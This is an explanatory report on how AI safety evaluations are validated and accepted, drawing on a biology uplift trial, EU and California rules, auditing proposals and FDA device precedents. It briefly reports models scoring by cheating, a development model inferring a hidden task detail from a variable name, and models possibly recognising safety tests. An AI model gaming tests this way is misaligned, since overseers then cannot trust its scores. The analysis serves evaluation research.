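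### A trial with 153 novices

OpenAI says laboratory studies might eventually show that Astra doesn't belong at the High level. Such studies can seem decisive because they measure what people can do with a model's help, not just how well the model answers questions.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

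Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out that AI helps novices. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the AI models could have cut the chance of success to a fifth or almost tripled it. The researchers would have needed about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling.

The results are only 2.6 times as probable if AI made no difference as they are if it doubled the success rate, using the underlying rate that best fits the data in each case. An official who started with odds of 4 to 1 against a doubling would finish at about 10 to 1.

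Other measurements in the trial were slightly more worrying. The AI group did better on four of five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

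Even a trial with thousands of people would have tested only the models of mid-2025. People may also have become better at using AI since then.

If the older models had clearly helped novices, newer ones would probably help at least as much, because developers seldom release a model that is worse at laboratory problems. The lack of a clear effect in 2025 is much weaker evidence about 2026 models. Regulators could reasonably use such a trial to justify stricter safeguards on later models, but not to justify removing safeguards.

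### Who can accept an AI evaluation

An AI developer usually chooses the test, runs it and accepts the result, whereas in sport WADA approves a test and a separate laboratory runs it. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the *Preparedness Framework* and recommends which safeguards a model needs. Its members may know the model better than anyone outside the company, but they work for OpenAI, which earns money from releasing it.

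Government institutes have less of this conflict of interest, but they have no power to approve models. They test models under agreements with developers. The British institute could report that Astra carried out simulated attacks, but it couldn't delay the release.

The European Commission has more authority. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce any serious risks that could spread across the Union. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve models before release.

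Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in 2025, which calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases. Under the Act, companies are eventually meant to show compliance by meeting harmonised standards. A company that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, much as an accredited doping laboratory is presumed to have followed the rules. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a first set, covering high-risk uses such as hiring and medical care, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

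California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. This makes it easier for outsiders to criticise an evaluation, but the law doesn't require anyone to accept the evaluation before the model is released.

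### Proposals for outside evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an outside audit deserves. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but at the highest they could rule out any serious deception by the company. The first level matches the best current practice. The second is a near-term goal for the leading developers, and requires more access to confidential information and a look at the company as a whole. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

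On this scale, even a well-run single evaluation can never provide much assurance. Brundage and colleagues argue that harm also comes from poor security and bad management, and can occur before a company releases a model. The July attack on Hugging Face is a good example. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they may gain from more auditing. Their proposal partly addresses this by calling for a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

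OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which of three claims each test is testing: that a model has an ability, that one model outperforms another, or that a safeguard withstands attack. Each claim calls for a different harness, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. Evaluators should also state the model's budget, because it can change the result. When the British institute gave a model ten times the text budget in one test, the model's hacking performance improved by up to 59%, and the improvement had not levelled off.

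The playbook also requires evaluators to check for misleading results, such as high scores that a model got by cheating. These requirements are sensible, and evaluators could follow them now. But the playbook doesn't settle how to test whether a model tends to misbehave, which was the issue that determined the outcome for GPT-6.1 Astra.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes three roles for outsiders in its report on third-party assessments. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claim with methods they choose, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum says assessors most often repeat tests whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This saves money, but it leaves results that pass by a wide margin unchecked, even though a broken test can produce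 them.

Of these proposals, the assurance levels are the most useful to an outsider judging how far to trust a conclusion, and OpenAI's playbook is the most useful to someone designing a test. The Forum describes its members' practices without setting a minimum, and it acknowledges that technical standards for these evaluations don't exist. None of the proposals gives a decision threshold. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) suggest acting only if confidence in the decision, given the evidence, exceeds a threshold fixed in advance according to the stakes and the relative severity of the two errors. They leave whoever applies the rule to choose the threshold and decide how to measure confidence.

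### Medical devices

Medicine is one field where AI systems need a regulator's approval. The FDA had authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices by 2025. One of them, IDx-DR, meets this high standard for a stand-alone test better than most. It checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) froze the software and set the performance targets before the trial. The system detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. Missing about one case in eight is tolerable here because the disease usually develops slowly and patients who test negative should return in a year, but it would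 be unacceptable in a test for a heart attack.

Most devices had weaker public evidence. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the FDA's summaries for 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 devices, the companies reported only retrospective studies, in which they ran the software on data collected earlier. For 93, the summaries reported no evaluation at more than one site. Of the 41 devices with a stated number of sites, four had been tested at one site and eight at two. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published.

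Tests at one hospital can mislead because software may learn features of that hospital's equipment and patients as well as signs of the disease. Wu and colleagues trained programs to find collapsed lungs on X-rays from one hospital system, and the programs did substantially worse on X-rays from two others. Retrospective data also can't show whether doctors will act on the software's warnings or learn to ignore them.

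Srivastava and Sah give an invented example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and both measure 94% accuracy, but only the first has good evidence that the system improves care. It introduced the system at random, so it can compare patients with and without it, and it records every case in which a doctor overrules the result. The second hospital let doctors use the system whenever they liked and kept only the accuracy figure.

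*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This doesn't prove that better studies would have prevented the recalls, because the two groups of devices may differ in other ways. A recall also often means a software correction rather than removal from sale. More than nine in ten devices had no recall, and the FDA had a way to deal with those that did.

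Hospitals can also adopt prediction software that has never been through the FDA. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, a supplier of medical records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan, it detected only 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of other stays, which gives a warning a likelihood ratio of about 2. Relying on the developer's figures alone would have served that hospital's sepsis patients poorly.

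### When the model changes before the test is ready

A critic could object that all these requirements suit technologies that change more slowly than AI. Toxicologists may need three to eight years to get a new method adopted, while OpenAI planned to replace its leading model after about a month. On this view, validating a test on GPT-6 Astra would take longer than the model stayed in use.

Evaluators can reply that they validate the test, not the model, so they can use the same test on several generations of models. This works only while the test is hard enough. OpenAI has retired its two older hacking tests because recent models do too well on them, and Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so that test can't measure whether another model is better.

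Frequent updates also make an old test result less reliable. Suppose the odds that a system is safe are 190 to 1 after a test, and each update has a 2% chance of making a safe system unsafe. After one update the odds fall to about 39 to 1, so an official who needs 99 to 1 can no longer rely on the original result. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

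Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. The plan specifies what the company may change, how it will test the changed version, and what results that version must achieve. A company that stays within the plan doesn't need a new authorisation for each update. AI developers could agree on similar plans with an outside body for small updates, though a new model with unfamiliar abilities would probably fall outside any plan written for the old one.

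Rapid development is a good reason to make passing results expire sooner and to prepare tests early. Accepting a weak test is still unjustified, because replacing the model doesn't undo harm it has already caused.

### The cost of waiting

Holding back a useful model also harms people. A model that can find unknown flaws in software can help defenders repair them, and every week of delay leaves those flaws open to attackers. Safeguards can also hinder users after release. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

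Delay matters more for AI than for most products because models go out of date quickly. Four weeks is about 0.5% of the life of a product that stays useful for 15 years, but almost 8% of the life of a model that stays useful for one.

Suppose the odds that such a model is safe are already 190 to 1, and a further independent test would take four weeks, wrongly clear 5% of unsafe models, and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. If a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the extra test prevents harm worth about 49% of the model's total benefit. False alarms lose about 5% of that benefit and the delay loses another 7%, so waiting is worthwhile, and would be even if the test took five months. If a false clearance is only nine times as bad, the test prevents harm worth 4.5% of the benefit, which is less than false alarms lose, so the developer should release the model without it.

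Competition makes waiting harder. A company may argue that if it holds back a dangerous model, a rival will release a similar one anyway, so its caution would prevent little harm. The argument can be correct for one company, but if every company acts on it, they will all release models that none of them should. Rules that apply to every developer deal with this better than voluntary delays.

A limited release can reduce both the harm from releasing an unsafe model and the harm from delaying a useful one. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities first, and then extend access to more defenders. This way, the defenders who need the model most don't have to wait for evidence that it is safe to release to everyone.

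### The criteria applied to AI

European drug regulators examine a single trial for consistency and plausibility, and both criteria are also useful for AI. A result is consistent if it holds across harnesses, languages and kinds of request. To judge plausibility, an evaluator can compare a score with those of earlier models. In a test of predicting which proteins bind to each other, Astra scored 0%, although the less capable Sol had scored 7.6%. An evaluator who sees a drop like that should examine the test before concluding that the ability has been lost. OpenAI has since retired this test, partly because some development versions of the model had inferred a hidden detail of the task from a variable name.

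| Criterion | What it requires for an AI system | Whether developers can meet it now |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The test catches models known to be dangerous and clears models known to be safe, for a stated use | Rarely. Evaluators can remove a model's refusals to create an unsafe one, but they have no varied collection of dangerous models. |
| Agreement | Separate evaluators get close results on the same version of a model | Partly. It is realistic for automated tests with shared settings, but harder for tests of behaviour. |
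| Acceptance | A body independent of the developer approves the test for a stated purpose | Yes for many medical devices. For general-purpose models, developers mostly accept their own tests. |
| Consistency | The result holds across harnesses, languages and kinds of request | Evaluators can check this now if they have the money and access. Many results will fail the check. |
| Plausibility | The result fits what is known about the model and its predecessors | Partly. Comparison with older models exposes odd scores, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities from its training. |
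| Confirmatory evidence | Evidence of another kind supports the main result | Yes for showing that an ability exists, as with Astra's hacking. It is much harder for showing safety, because most of the evidence comes from tests that the model may recognise. |
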